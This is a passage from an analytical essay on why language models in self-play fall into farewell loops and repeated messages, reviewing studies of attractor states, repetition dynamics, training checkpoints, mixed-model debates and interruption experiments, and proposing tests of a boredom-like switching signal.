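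Exit rates matched for repetition would be more informative than additional conversations of the same kind, and they would be easy to collect. An experimenter could edit one real conversation into four versions of equal length, one for each row of the table, and run each version 50 times with an exit offered at the end. At the probabilities above, the version with repetition but no goodbye would produce about 20 exits if staleness matters and two or three if it doesn't.

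The edits would have to be convincing, because a model that notices something artificial in the transcript might leave for that reason. In another part of the April 2026 tests, Anthropic had Claude models rewrite users' messages from real coding sessions and then asked them to tell the imitations from the originals. Stronger models were better at this, and the models' ability to detect imitations was improving faster than their ability to write convincing ones. Using real messages from other conversations, instead of newly written ones, would reduce the risk.

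A more basic gap is that no published experiment has given Mythos Preview a way to leave. The pairs that talk about being unable to conclude are instances of Mythos Preview, while the pairs that left after seven turns are instances of Opus 4, a model from a year earlier that ends conversations very differently. Mythos Preview would probably use an exit too, given how often it writes that it wants to finish. But until someone publishes that experiment, the claim that its farewells come from a blocked wish to leave rests on combining two experiments with two models.

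### Why the models don't change the subject

A model that can't leave a stale conversation can still change the subject. Mythos Preview seems able to do this. It detects the loop, since it writes about failing to end it. It can also start a new activity, since the two instances in Anthropic's excerpts had moved from discussing uncertainty to writing a sonnet. Yet after the first goodbye, they mostly exchange more goodbyes.

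The simplest explanation is that wanting to stop is different from wanting to do something else. Someone who has finished a good meal doesn't want more food, even though the food hasn't become boring. The two instances had talked, written their poem and reached an ending that both seemed pleased with. If they were finished and not bored, functional theories of boredom wouldn't predict a change of subject. The long farewell would then have happened because they had to keep replying with nothing left to do.

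Politeness could also keep a bored model from changing the subject. Schegloff and Sacks point out that people who raise a new topic while a conversation is closing tend to mark it as out of place, with a phrase such as "by the way". A new topic without such a phrase is unusual after a goodbye, and a model trained on human text will give it a low probability. Promises to stop make changing the subject even harder. A model that has just agreed to let its partner have the last word would openly break that agreement by asking about volcanoes, while a single emoji would break it as little as the script allows.

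This explanation predicts that the goodbyes keep the models in the loop. An experimenter could test this by deleting the goodbyes from the transcript, keeping everything up to the finished sonnet, and letting the same two instances continue. If they start something new, the goodbyes were preventing a switch. If they go straight back to thanking each other, the cause is whatever first made them close the conversation.

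Consideration for the partner may also keep a model exchanging farewells. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models for behaviour that looks like concern for another model's welfare, without assuming that such concern causes it. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most. It was the most likely to support a program that expressed distress and, when designing experiments on other models, to include protections such as tools for leaving an interaction. It also showed more of this regard towards Claude models than towards others, and in self-play the partner is always another instance of the same model. Such a model might keep answering because leaving a friendly message without a reply seems unkind. Its signal to switch would then be outweighed rather than blocked, and telling it that its partner is a simple program that returns stock phrases should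 make it more likely to drop the farewell.

The models could also be in the "desire bind", bored but with nothing to turn to. This would fit how their small joint tasks fade within a few turns. The sonnet shows that a pair can find something to do, but it took up the middle of one conversation and left them nothing to continue with.

These explanations make different predictions about a model that has two commands, one to end the conversation and one to receive a new subject from the script. On Elpidorou's account, boredom should move an agent towards satisfactory engagement. A person who leaves a dull party can go on to something better, but a model instance that ends its only conversation doesn't go on to anything else. A bored model should therefore prefer the new subject, while one that is finished with the conversation should prefer to leave. A model that does neither may lack a signal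 to switch, it may be content with the farewells, or its politeness may be outweighing its boredom.

The experimenter could then remove the exit and keep only the command that requests a new subject. A model that had only been trying to end the conversation would probably go back to saying goodbye, while a bored one would request a new subject. Opus 4's early exits don't show which it would do, because it had no command for changing the subject when it left after seven turns.

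## Word-for-word loops and how they change with training

Politeness may explain why two models keep exchanging farewells, but not why two instances of GPT-5.2 sent the same line about climbing grades back and forth. A language model's tendency to copy is strongest in a loop of identical messages. This complicates what looks like the strongest evidence that models lack a switching signal, since such a loop is also the easiest kind for a model to detect.

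### What different models fall back on

The GPT-5.2 loop comes from *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, the February 2026 study by aryaj, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan. Each self-play conversation ran for 30 turns and started from one of five seed prompts, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" Each model ended up in roughly the same state whichever prompt it received.

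GPT-5.2 instances build frameworks by writing numbered revisions of plans and protocols, and they do something similar when the seed prompt asks for a conversation about climbing. The conversation starts with ordinary questions about climbing styles and moves on to why grades differ between gyms. One instance then offers a script for calming an argument about grades, and the two shorten it to a single sentence. Once the other instance has approved the sentence, they send it back and forth, shorten it again, and repeat the shorter version. The loop therefore starts after the instances have finished one task and before they start another, which is when Danckert and colleagues expect boredom.

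The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 nine rules against its habits, including bans on designing systems, numbering versions and writing code. The next conversation began with a discussion of feeling busy but not satisfied. By turn 22, one instance was asking its partner to choose two words from fixed lists to determine a ten-minute exercise. The last message was a procedure for writing one rough paragraph. GPT-5.2 changed what it was doing, but only to return to its usual activity. As with Claude Opus 4, this looks more like drift than the effect of a switching signal.

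Three more conversations with the same rules and a seed prompt about climbing stayed on that topic. They became very technical, tracing how one badly placed foot leads to the next mistake, but the published excerpts contain no repeated line. The grades loop may therefore have resulted more from GPT-5.2's tendency to polish scripts than from a lack of things to say about climbing.

Other models behave differently. Two instances of Grok 4.1 Fast escalate into strings of invented cosmic words. Claude Opus 4.5 gets stuck less than most models, but its instances do loop when ending a conversation. In one case, they agree they have finished, exchange several empty messages, joke that even the silence has become a routine, and say goodbye again. In another set of conversations in the study, goodbyes took up 30–50% of the turns.

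Five conversations per model are too few to establish how common these behaviors are. Even if all five end the same way, the true rate could be as low as about 55%. One reader found the seed prompts "vaguely hippie-ish" and suggested telling the models plainly that they were in a test. The researcher who replied had also worried about this, but pointed out that GPT-5.2 behaved similarly when asked about climbing. Another reader doubted that the Opus 4.5 conversations had used the stated instruction, because both instances seemed to know immediately that they were talking to an AI. A different instruction would affect comparisons between models more than the evidence that loops occur.

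### OLMo during training

The study's most useful data on training come from OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training). The researchers ran the same self-play experiment on checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, preference training (DPO) and reinforcement learning.

Early in supervised fine-tuning, at step 1000, an instance lists the ways it can help and adds a long chain of postscripts, each offering more help, and its partner replies with the same message. By step 6000, the messages are coherent paragraphs, but all five conversations fall into word-for-word cycles. In the Instruct version of OLMo, which answers without reasoning first, these loops consist of empty assistant phrases and begin between turns 2 and 11.

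After DPO, the Instruct version produces much more varied text, including programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot moves forward. The conversations are richest early in reinforcement learning, at steps 50 and 500, when they cover physics, gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid. By step 2300, four of the five conversations are what the researchers call "zen", with each speaker writing little more than that it is present and waiting. In the example from the released model, one instance writes only "Yes" and the other promises to always be there.

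This sequence seems to combine results from two versions of the model. The variety after DPO comes from the Instruct version, while the numbered fine-tuning checkpoints have file names from Think, the version trained to reason before answering. The researchers conclude that the finished OLMo models have no single attractor state. The models talk about many subjects, and some conversations end in farewells whose wording changes every turn but whose structure and sentiment stay the same.

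Variety increased and then fell over OLMo's training, but it should have stayed high if training had gradually given the model a switching signal. A simpler explanation is that each stage changes which messages the model is most likely to write when it has no task. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to offer help, and when the other speaker offers help without asking for anything, a natural reply is another offer. Two models trained this way can get stuck on their second message without any failure to notice boredom, because neither has started an activity that could become boring.

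### Measuring the repetition

One reader of the study measured repetition with a compression program, which shrinks a file by storing repeated passages only once. More repetitive files have higher compression ratios (original size divided by compressed size). The table gives the ratios for the 32-billion-parameter Think version of OLMo, with more than one file for several checkpoints.

| Training stage | Compression ratios |
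|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 1000 | 17.0, 24.2, 42.9, 53.7 |
| Step 3000 | 28.0, 29.9 |
| Step 6000 | 23.3, 35.1, 40.3 |
| Step 9000 | 34.7, 35.5 |
| Step 10790 | 20.5, 30.4 |
| After DPO | 15.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 100 | 15.5 |
| Step 400 | 14.6 |
| Step 750 | 17.3 |
| Released model | 17.3 |

The ratios support the claim that repetition drops after supervised fine-tuning, since every file from that stage has a higher ratio than the file after DPO. They don't support the researchers' description of step 6000 as the low point, because the four files from step 1000 differ more from each other than the checkpoints do. Trinity Large, an open-weight model, has the highest ratio, 57.3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 score between about 10 and 12.

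Even those lower figures are high for English prose, which usually compresses by a factor of three or four, so the files probably store some text more than once. The figures are therefore useful mainly for comparing similar files. They also miss repetition of meaning, since models that repeat a farewell with a new metaphor every turn produce text that compresses fairly poorly.

Experiments on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, also link loops to training by imitation. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave such models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. When the software always picked the most probable token, a small model trained on a larger one's output looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for the larger model. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) used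 puzzles and long calculations designed to cause loops. One model trained on another's reasoning repeated whole statements in 45% of its answers, compared with under 3% for every base model and ordinary chat model they tested. However, another model trained by imitation did so in only 6%. These models were also stuck on hard problems rather than out of things to do.

### Why repetition feeds itself

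In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition increases the chance of more repetition. They pasted a sentence into a model's input up to 100 times and recorded the probability the model gave to each word of the next copy. For example, "oranges" is more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words, and the probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. They rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, which may be why OLMo's stock offers of help turned into loops so quickly.

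A small increase in the probability of repeating each token makes a large difference to the probability of repeating a whole message. Suppose the model must choose the same 20 tokens again to repeat a message. The probabilities here are invented.

| Copies already in the transcript | Probability of each token | Probability of repeating the whole message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | about 1 in a million |
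| 1 | 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 98% |

If each message has a 98% chance of being copied, the loop has about a two-in-three chance of lasting another 20 messages. A switching signal could end the loop by changing only the first token of a message. If the signal cut the probability of copying that token from 0.999 to 0.5, the chance of another copy would fall from 98% to 49%, and ten more in a row would become very unlikely. A long loop therefore shows that any switching signal is weak compared with the model's tendency to copy at the start of each message.

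A model may learn to copy from very little training data. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model to find paths through a graph and included loops in only one of every thousand examples. The model's first steps hardly changed, but once it had begun to loop, the probability that it would repeat the loop rose towards 1. Human writing also contains few examples of how to stop repeating. In the encyclopedia text that Xu and colleagues used, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before, so a model is rarely trained on what a person does after the tenth repetition.

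Another result from the graph experiment resembles the "desire bind" of bored people who can't choose anything to do. At each junction, the training examples moved towards the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. At one junction, the model couldn't distinguish the correct path from four others. If it split the 70% evenly among the five, each path got 14%, less than the 30% for going back. Software that always picks the most probable option would then go back every time, even though the five paths have a combined probability of 70%.

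A model in a stale conversation could likewise have a high total probability of changing the subject but a low probability for each possible subject. How much this matters depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At a high enough temperature, the model in the example would move on most of the time. New subjects also often start with the same words, such as "By the way", so their probabilities partly add up.

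### When copying beats a reason to stop

A word-for-word loop doesn't show whether the model had any internal reason to stop. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested a case where the reason to stop is known because it is in the transcript. A model sends a command to some software, the command fails, and both the command and the error message go into the transcript before the model tries again. The error message ought to make the model less likely to repeat the command.

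In all six small models that Gumaan tested, a command became more likely to be chosen again after it failed. With four commands to choose from, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the command had been received. The command's presence in the transcript accounted for 83% of the increase, and the report that it had failed made little difference. When the task was repairing programs, the error messages did push the models slightly away from the failed code, but the tendency to copy it was stronger, as we would expect if a signal to switch were present but outweighed.

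Gumaan then changed the transcript. Describing the failure without quoting the command removed 76% of the effect, which suggests that rewording the earlier messages of a loop would weaken the pull towards copying. Telling the model not to repeat the command did not help, which casts some doubt on the precaution of instructing models in conversation experiments not to repeat themselves.

Gumaan's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and size seems to matter a great deal. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had models choose among ten buttons with different average rewards, after showing them a history in which one button had been pressed up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time and became more certain as the repetitions increased. The 27-billion-parameter version chose it only 14% of the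 time and became less certain.

A switching signal might produce growing uncertainty after repetition. However, the larger model mostly chose the button that had given the best rewards so far instead of trying new ones, so it wasn't seeking novelty. The experiment also gave it a goal and a list of alternatives, which two models talking freely don't have. The experiment does show that language models don't necessarily have a strong pull towards copying, so the claim that copying alone explains a loop in a large model such as GPT-5.2 needs separate evidence.

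### Cycles of two

Many of the loops in the February study alternate between two messages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, studied a similar alternation when a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output. Over 15 rounds, each paraphrase came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier more than the one just before it.

Wang and colleagues measured the pattern by comparing every version Tᵢ with the one two steps before it. If d is the share of the text that someone would have to edit to turn one into the other, and M is the number of rounds, the score is

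τ = 1 − (average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂) for i = 3 to M).

A score of 1 means a perfect two-step cycle. For English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86.

The cycles were hard to break. They continued even when the experimenters switched at random between four prompts or had four different models take turns. Raising the temperature made the versions differ more but didn't end the alternation until the text became nonsense. Instructions to use more varied grammar lowered the score only from 0.80 to 0.67. The procedure favoured stable cycles, though, because in each round the experimenters generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one. Picking one of the ten at random weakened the cycle.

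According to Wang and colleagues, the cycles occur because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so the model can easily go back. They found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translating a text into another language and back. Some conversations are reversible too. Two of the OLMo instances alternated between "Thank you for your understanding" and a statement that the assistant has no personal desires. Each message is a plausible reply to the other.

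These experiments provide little evidence about whether the model lacks a switching signal, because it usually saw only the latest version and had no way to detect that it had written the same thing two rounds earlier. In a variation that came closer to a test, Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both. The model then settled into a cycle of three versions, returning to each one as soon as the instruction allowed. A switching signal that compared a message with only the last one or two could fail in the same way, and two models might rotate through three goodbyes indefinitely.

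### Longer prompts and changes of subject

If staleness makes an agent more likely to move on, models should change the subject more often as a conversation gets longer, provided it also gets staler. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, seem to find the opposite. They prove that in a simplified language model, under certain conditions, the chance of changing topic falls towards zero as the input grows. They contrast this with human conversation, where they say long discussions encourage the mind to jump to other topics.

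The proof relies on counting how often tokens appear in the input. In the simplified model, each topic ranks some tokens above others, and the topic can change only if a low-ranked token appears more often than every token of the highest rank. This can happen by chance in a short input. If the top-ranked tokens are also the most common on average, it becomes less likely as the input grows, just as a slightly biased coin becomes less likely to land mostly on its less likely side as the number of tosses increases.

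This is weak evidence about boredom because the simplified model can only choose tokens that already appear in its input, so it can't bring up a new subject however stale the old one is. It also has one layer, while modern models have dozens.

Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez then tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 on 100 scientific papers. Each model continued the opening words of a paper's abstract, once with added passages from that paper and once with added passages from an unrelated paper. Similar continuations meant that the unrelated passages hadn't drawn the model off topic. The continuations became more similar as the opening grew from 10 to 150 words, and a further test with up to 1,210 words gave consistent results.

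The result is evidence that length alone doesn't make these models drift off topic. But a longer abstract doesn't get stale, because each sentence adds information about the paper. The task also requires the model to stay on the subject, so an agent with a working switching signal would have stayed too. Similarity between continuations measures how well a model resists distraction, not whether it would choose to do something else if it were free to.

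An experimenter would have to vary length and repetition separately to test the prediction about staleness. One group of models could receive 1,200 words that develop a subject, and a second group could receive 1,200 words that repeat the same few points. Both groups could then write about anything. The second group should change the subject more often if repetition strengthens a switching signal, and less often if copying dominates.

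### Missing or outweighed

Word-for-word loops are therefore weaker evidence of a missing signal than they first appear, because a model could have a weak signal that copying outweighs. Gumaan's experiment makes this credible in small models, since a reason to stop sometimes had a measurable effect but not enough to overcome copying. It doesn't show that models detect staleness on their own, because the error message explicitly stated that something was wrong.

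Loops that change their wording are stronger evidence against a signal based on learning progress than loops of identical messages, because word-for-word copying explains less of their persistence. For example, OLMo's instances exchange farewell blessings that arrange harbours, tides and stars differently every turn. The model may still be copying the structure, however, and these loops are harder to detect as repetition.

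Training can also teach a model to avoid repeating itself. In another version of the graph task, Pipis and colleagues had a model choose repeatedly among five equally good paths. When the software always picked the most probable option, the model kept returning to a few paths and visited one almost 12 times on average. They then changed the training examples so that paths already visited became slightly less likely. The retrained model never visited a path twice under the same setting. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to lower the probability of a sentence each time it repeats, which reduced loops without making the text worse.

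In both cases, the model learned to move away from what it had already done, which is most of what a switching signal has to do. The results suggest that imitation doesn't reliably teach this unless the examples include it. They don't show whether a large chat model has learned a weaker version from people who change the subject or from graders who mark down repetitive answers.

### Naming a loop without leaving it

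In one conversation from the February study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast invent a colour called "synchroil", supposedly the colour of AIs recognising each other. They write a covenant in its honour and hold a rite. Claude then warns of "pattern-lock" and says they are "iterating on our own outputs". It suggests ending the conversation might honour the colour better than continuing until it fades. Grok agrees. Before long, they are sending each other the same row of symbols, followed by the same row with the words "Synchroil rests".

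Claude described the loop accurately and proposed a remedy, but the conversation then repeated itself more exactly than before. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) uses a psychological framework from Nelson and Narens that separates monitoring, which is tracking how one's own thinking is going, from control, which is using that information to change what one does. A system can have either without the other. A switching signal needs both, and Claude may have had only monitoring.

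Language models show this split elsewhere. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes models that have information about their own reliability but fail to use it when choosing what to do. In the button experiment, 87% of the models' written reasoning was correct, but when it was correct, they still chose the option that had given the best rewards so far 64% of the time. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in simple grid worlds, where some failures came from how a model turned information into action rather than from missing information.

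Duan and colleagues found that the information needed to detect a loop also exists inside models. A simple classifier that read a model's internal activity could tell looping from normal reasoning with at least 99% accuracy. The sentences began to repeat in meaning before they repeated word for word, which provided an early warning. But the classifier was the experimenters' tool, and they didn't show that the model itself used this information to recognise the loop.

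The conversation with Grok is also an imperfect example of failed control. Claude proposed ending the exchange, which the script didn't allow, and the two models did abandon their long rites for a few symbols. If Claude was trying to stop, the symbols may have been as close as it could get. But it didn't suggest another subject, although nothing prevented it. The remark is therefore consistent with a signal that could only lead Claude to try to end the conversation, and also with one that had no effect on behaviour.

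Or Claude may not have detected anything. People write "we're going in circles" in arguments and meetings, and a model can learn when the remark fits without monitoring itself. Claude models also seem prone to commenting on their situation. In *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, an account of a weekend spent connecting two Claudes, they either argue about which is the real Claude or work out that they are in a test and greet the person running it. A remark about being in a loop could be part of the same habit. Duan and colleagues found that remarks about being stuck, followed by a promise to try something else, often came shortly before a loop of repeated statements.

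To test whether Claude's complaints about pattern-lock come from detecting repetition or are learned commentary, an experimenter could change the messages that precede them. One version of the transcript would repeat itself, and another would keep the same tone and length but develop new ideas. If Claude complained equally often in both, the complaints would be learned commentary. If it complained mainly in the repetitive version, it would be detecting the repetition, at least well enough to describe it.

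Testing whether the remark affects behaviour requires a second comparison. The experimenter would continue the conversation from the same point many times, keeping the remark in half of the runs and replacing it in the other half with an ordinary message of the same length. If the models changed the subject equally often in both halves, naming the loop would have done nothing to end it. A signal that Claude never put into words might still be affecting both halves equally, and editing the remark would not reveal it.

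## What a new partner or a new subject does to a loop

When a model talks to a copy of itself, each copy receives little that it wouldn't have written itself. Experimenters can introduce something new by pairing two different models or inserting a new subject into the text, and the result helps explain why a loop persists. If a model then writes something fresh, it was able to change activity but didn't start the change itself. If it soon returns to the old pattern, any switching signal it has is too weak to overcome whatever draws it back.

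### Conversations as paths

Ko and Geiping ran debates on topics ranging from the death penalty to Pokémon GO. They instructed one model to support a position and the other to oppose it. They ran the same debates in self-play and in mixed play, so they could measure the partner's effect.

The 384 numbers that represent each reply place it at a point, like coordinates on a map, and replies with similar content are close together. A conversation is a path through these points, ending at its final message. In self-play, the paths start close together because every model receives the same opening, and then they separate by model.

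Ko and Geiping compared where different models' paths end. For each model, they took the average squared distance between its end points and those of the nearest other model, then divided it by the average squared distance of its own end points from their centre. The ratio was above 1 for every model, which they take as evidence that each has its own end region.

However, no model could have scored below 1. Call the spread of a model's end points W, and let D be the average squared distance from the other model's end points to the centre of the first model's. The average squared distance between the two sets is then W + D, so

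score = (W + D) / W = 1 + D/W.

Two models with identical end points would have D = W and a score of 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, which is possible because their nearest neighbour, Gemini Flash, had much more tightly grouped end points.

Another measure, the silhouette score, gives better evidence that the regions differ, though not by much. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when points tend to be closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The end points scored 0.07 when Ko and Geiping grouped them by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. Some debates also ended in similar places when they repeated them with different random choices. So where a conversation ends depends more on the model than on the topic, as Ko and Geiping conclude, but the regions overlap a good deal.

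Even clearly separate regions wouldn't show that the models lack a switching signal. The experimenters assigned the topic, so a model that stayed on it was following instructions, and a model can keep its style while changing the subject. The replies gradually moved further from the opening topic over the 20 turns.

### How far one model pulls another

For each topic, Ko and Geiping draw a straight line from the point where model A ends in self-play to the point where model B does. They then look at where A ends when it talks to B. "Partnerward pull" is how far A has moved along the line, as a fraction of the line's length. If a and b are the two self-play end points and m is A's end point in mixed play,

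pull = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|².

A pull of 0 means A has moved no closer to B's usual ending along the line, and a pull of 1 means it has moved the full distance. Sideways movement doesn't change the pull.

The average pull ranged from 0.266 for Claude Haiku to 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano. Haiku therefore stayed closest to its usual behavior, and four of its five partners clearly shifted more toward Haiku than Haiku did toward them. GPT-4.1 nano was measured with only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so its figure may reflect the similarity of two OpenAI models more than a general tendency to shift toward a partner.

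Ko and Geiping also measured contraction, which is how much closer together two models end in mixed play than in self-play. Over 17 pairings, the distance between the two models shrank by 23.6% on average. It shrank by 68% for the two OpenAI models, but Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart.

Contraction is better evidence of influence than pull is, because it would be roughly zero if the two models had no effect on each other. Pull can appear even if the models never talked. In a space with 384 dimensions, the random quirks of one run nearly always take its ending further from the other model's. A second run has different quirks, so it can seem to have moved towards the other model.

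A new partner did little to take a model somewhere that neither would reach alone. The models moved sideways by an average of 0.82 of the line's length, but a model's endings also vary from topic to topic in self-play. When Ko and Geiping replaced the mixed-play ending with the same model's self-play ending on another topic, the sideways distance was still 0.75. The new partner therefore added only about 9% to the ordinary variation. It mainly drew the model towards the partner's own habits, and as the two grow more alike, each has less that is new to offer the other.

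### Different partners still get stuck

A different partner doesn't reliably prevent a loop. Ko and Geiping had another language model rate the agreement in messages on a scale from −1 to 1, and it rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three. Direct rebuttals became rarer and the vocabulary narrowed. In a debate on school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite began by complimenting each other's arguments and by the end wrote little but compliments, with each repeatedly calling the other's dedication or commitment "inspiring".

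The two base models that Maiti and colleagues connected were also different from each other, and most of their conversations became repetitive. One that began with train stations at night turned into a list of local places the speaker likes to go, including the library, the bank and the auto parts store. Some of the conversations that didn't loop changed subject abruptly, such as to computer code or columns of numbers. These jumps show that a pair can leave a subject without detecting that it was stale, especially since each model received only its partner's latest output.

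In all of these experiments, the partners were together from the start. A better test would introduce the new partner after a loop had formed. The newcomer could open with an ordinary question, while the other model kept the whole repetitive transcript in its input. If that model answered and carried on normally, it could still do something else. If it drew the newcomer into the loop, the transcript would be the likely cause. The experiment would also need newcomers who arrive before any loop has formed, because a chat model treats its partner as a user and will usually answer a user's question whether or not it is bored. If boredom is a signal to switch, the model should take up the new subject more readily when the old one is stale.

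Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. The rating model estimated how much of each message was such commentary, and Haiku's share rose from 6.5% in the first three turns to 47.6% in the last three. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether it and Gemini Flash Lite had really "stress-tested this consensus". Gemini praised the observation and began to examine the conversation in the same way.

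We would expect a rising share of such comments if Haiku detected staleness, but Ko and Geiping didn't check whether the comments followed repetition or just came late in the conversation. Gemini's comments are even weaker evidence, because it may have been following its partner's lead. Researchers who count remarks about going in circles in mixed play should therefore give the most weight to the model that makes the first one.

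### Making a model keep writing

Experimenters can also change the subject by inserting text into a loop. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, did this with a model that kept continuing its own output, and checked whether the change lasted. It seldom did when the software kept only the most recent text and the inserted passage eventually dropped out of the model's input. Changes lasted more often when the model could see the full history. Most of the experiments used one small model, GPT-4o mini, but they suggest that inserting text once may not be enough to change the subject lastingly.

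*Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) tested repeated pushes on base models, mainly a 30-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family. Each model started from a single sentence, such as one about a baker whose count of the loaves is different every morning, and had to continue the text for 4,500 tokens. The software blocked the token that ends a document, so the model could not stop, just as two chat models cannot stop when a script requires them to reply.

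Without any help, the model fell into repetition within a few hundred tokens. One text repeated "Highly recommended" for about 2,000 tokens, and others turned into a table of three-digit numbers or the answer key to an English exam. Claude Opus 5 rated short passages from 0 to 10 for surprise, meaning how unexpected they were given the preceding text, and these texts averaged 0.45.

Ono Filho first added a repetition penalty called habituation, after the way animals respond less to something they meet repeatedly. Language models don't habituate during a conversation, so the software has to do it for them. Each time a token has appeared in the last 512 tokens, its probability is divided by 1.15:

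new probability ∝ old probability / 1.15ᵐ,

where m is the number of appearances. Compared with a token that hasn't appeared, one that has appeared five times becomes about half as likely as before, and one that has appeared ten times about a quarter as likely.

Habituation resembles a switching signal because it grows with repetition and pushes the model towards something different. But the penalty applies to words, so the model can avoid it by choosing new words while staying on the same subject. A switching signal that tracked only wording would have the same weakness. Habituation removed most of the literal loops and raised surprise to 1.60, but the text remained dull, and a stronger penalty made no detectable difference.

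### Inserting a new subject

The larger improvement came from interruptions. Every 150 or 300 tokens, the software inserted the beginning of a new sentence, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". Nothing marked it as someone else's writing. In the baker's story, the model continued this opening with an old woman at a window and a cat that keeps falling ill and recovering.

A switching signal has to detect that a change is needed and then change the activity, but an interruption does only the second. An interruption also supplies the new subject, which boredom, on most accounts, doesn't do.

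Ono Filho had the judge rate only the model's own text, starting 32 tokens after the inserted words. Among passages that the model had not copied from its earlier text, those written after interruptions scored 1.2 to 1.4 points higher for surprise than those written with habituation alone. They also scored higher for connection, by 0.7 to 0.9 points. The connection score reflects how sensibly a passage joins distant parts of the text or something old with something new.

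These gains are modest, since the interrupted text still scored only about 3 out of 10 for surprise. The main result held in a repeat with ten new opening sentences and predictions written in advance, but the gain in surprise on uncopied text was smaller, at 0.8 points. A judge from another company ranked the conditions in much the same order. So did three human readers when they rated surprise, although some passages they read included the inserted sentences. The readers also found the uninterrupted text with habituation the most coherent.

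Ono Filho then tested what makes an interruption work. The table shows average surprise when the software interrupted the text every 300 tokens. In some texts the model could still see everything it had written, while in others it could see only the opening sentence and what the software had just inserted.

| What the software inserted | Earlier text kept | Earlier text removed |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph break | 1.47 | 2.07 |
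| A new subject | 2.90 | 3.75 |

A paragraph break gives the model a chance to start something else, but the model scored no higher with it than with habituation alone. Letting the model end its document and begin another of its own choosing didn't raise surprise either. These base models gained little from a chance to switch until they also received a new subject. They resemble people in a "desire bind", though the experiment doesn't show that they wanted a change.

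Repeating the experiment with new openings made this contrast less certain. Paragraph breaks did somewhat better in the repeat, and on uncopied text the advantage of a new subject over a break was too small to distinguish from chance.

Removing the earlier text also helped, as we would expect if repetition in the transcript encourages more repetition. But this raised surprise less than a new subject did, so copying is probably not the only thing that kept these texts dull. However, a model that sees only its opening sentence may also keep retelling the same story.

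The software's insertions helped only when they gave the model something new to continue. Inserting the opening sentence again, or a passage from the model's earlier text, worked no better than not interrupting. Short phrases that returned to the beginning but left a new sentence to finish, such as "It came back to where it had started, of course", worked about as well as a new subject.

### The loop returns at a larger scale

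The software used only four new subjects and repeated them in the same order. The model learned the pattern, and whenever "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," came up again, it tended to write what it had written the last time. With interruptions every 150 or 300 tokens, 65–80% of the passages that followed were mostly word-for-word copies of earlier text.

The copied text was often at least 600 tokens back. Habituation counts only the last 512 tokens, so it did not include these copies. The judge rated many of them as surprising because it could see only 600 tokens. Copying inflated connection the most. With interruptions every 150 tokens, connection seemed to rise by 2.4 points, but only by 0.7 once Ono Filho left out the copies.

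A staleness signal that covered too little of the transcript would miss this cycle of four subjects, which resembles the three-version cycles that Wang and colleagues found. A researcher who compared each message only with the previous one would also miss the cycle and conclude that these models kept changing the subject.

The judge read whole texts with the inserted sentences removed and found no integrated document in any condition. Interruptions every 150 tokens made individual passages fresher, but the same fragments kept returning, so the whole texts scored 0.1 for surprise, compared with 1.4 for habituation alone. Even when the software removed the earlier text, which made copying impossible, the model produced separate pieces that returned to the opening sentence.

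Frequent changes of subject are a poor measure of whether a switching signal works, because an agent that drops every subject after a paragraph may never become engaged in any of them.

Ono Filho found a similar limit on a programming problem, where a computer could check the results. The model wrote rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. Interruptions that suggested a new angle increased the average number of different working rules from 1.8 to 5.1 per text, but the best rule did not improve. Nothing in the set-up selected the model's better ideas and developed them.

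### A clock against a monitor

The result closest to theories of boredom concerns when to interrupt. Ono Filho began with a system, inspired by research on human creativity, in which a monitor chose when to interrupt. It tracked how far the meaning of the recent words had shifted and how uncertain the model was about the next token. The simpler alternative was a clock that interrupted at fixed intervals.

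To compare the monitor and the clock fairly, Ono Filho used the same set of inserted phrases for both, which led back to the opening sentence, and set the clock to interrupt every 900 tokens, about as often as the monitor did. The passages after the interruptions scored 3.09 for surprise with the monitor and 3.08 with the clock. An early draft of the study had reported a large advantage for the clock, but that advantage disappeared once the judge stopped rating the inserted phrases as the model's own work.

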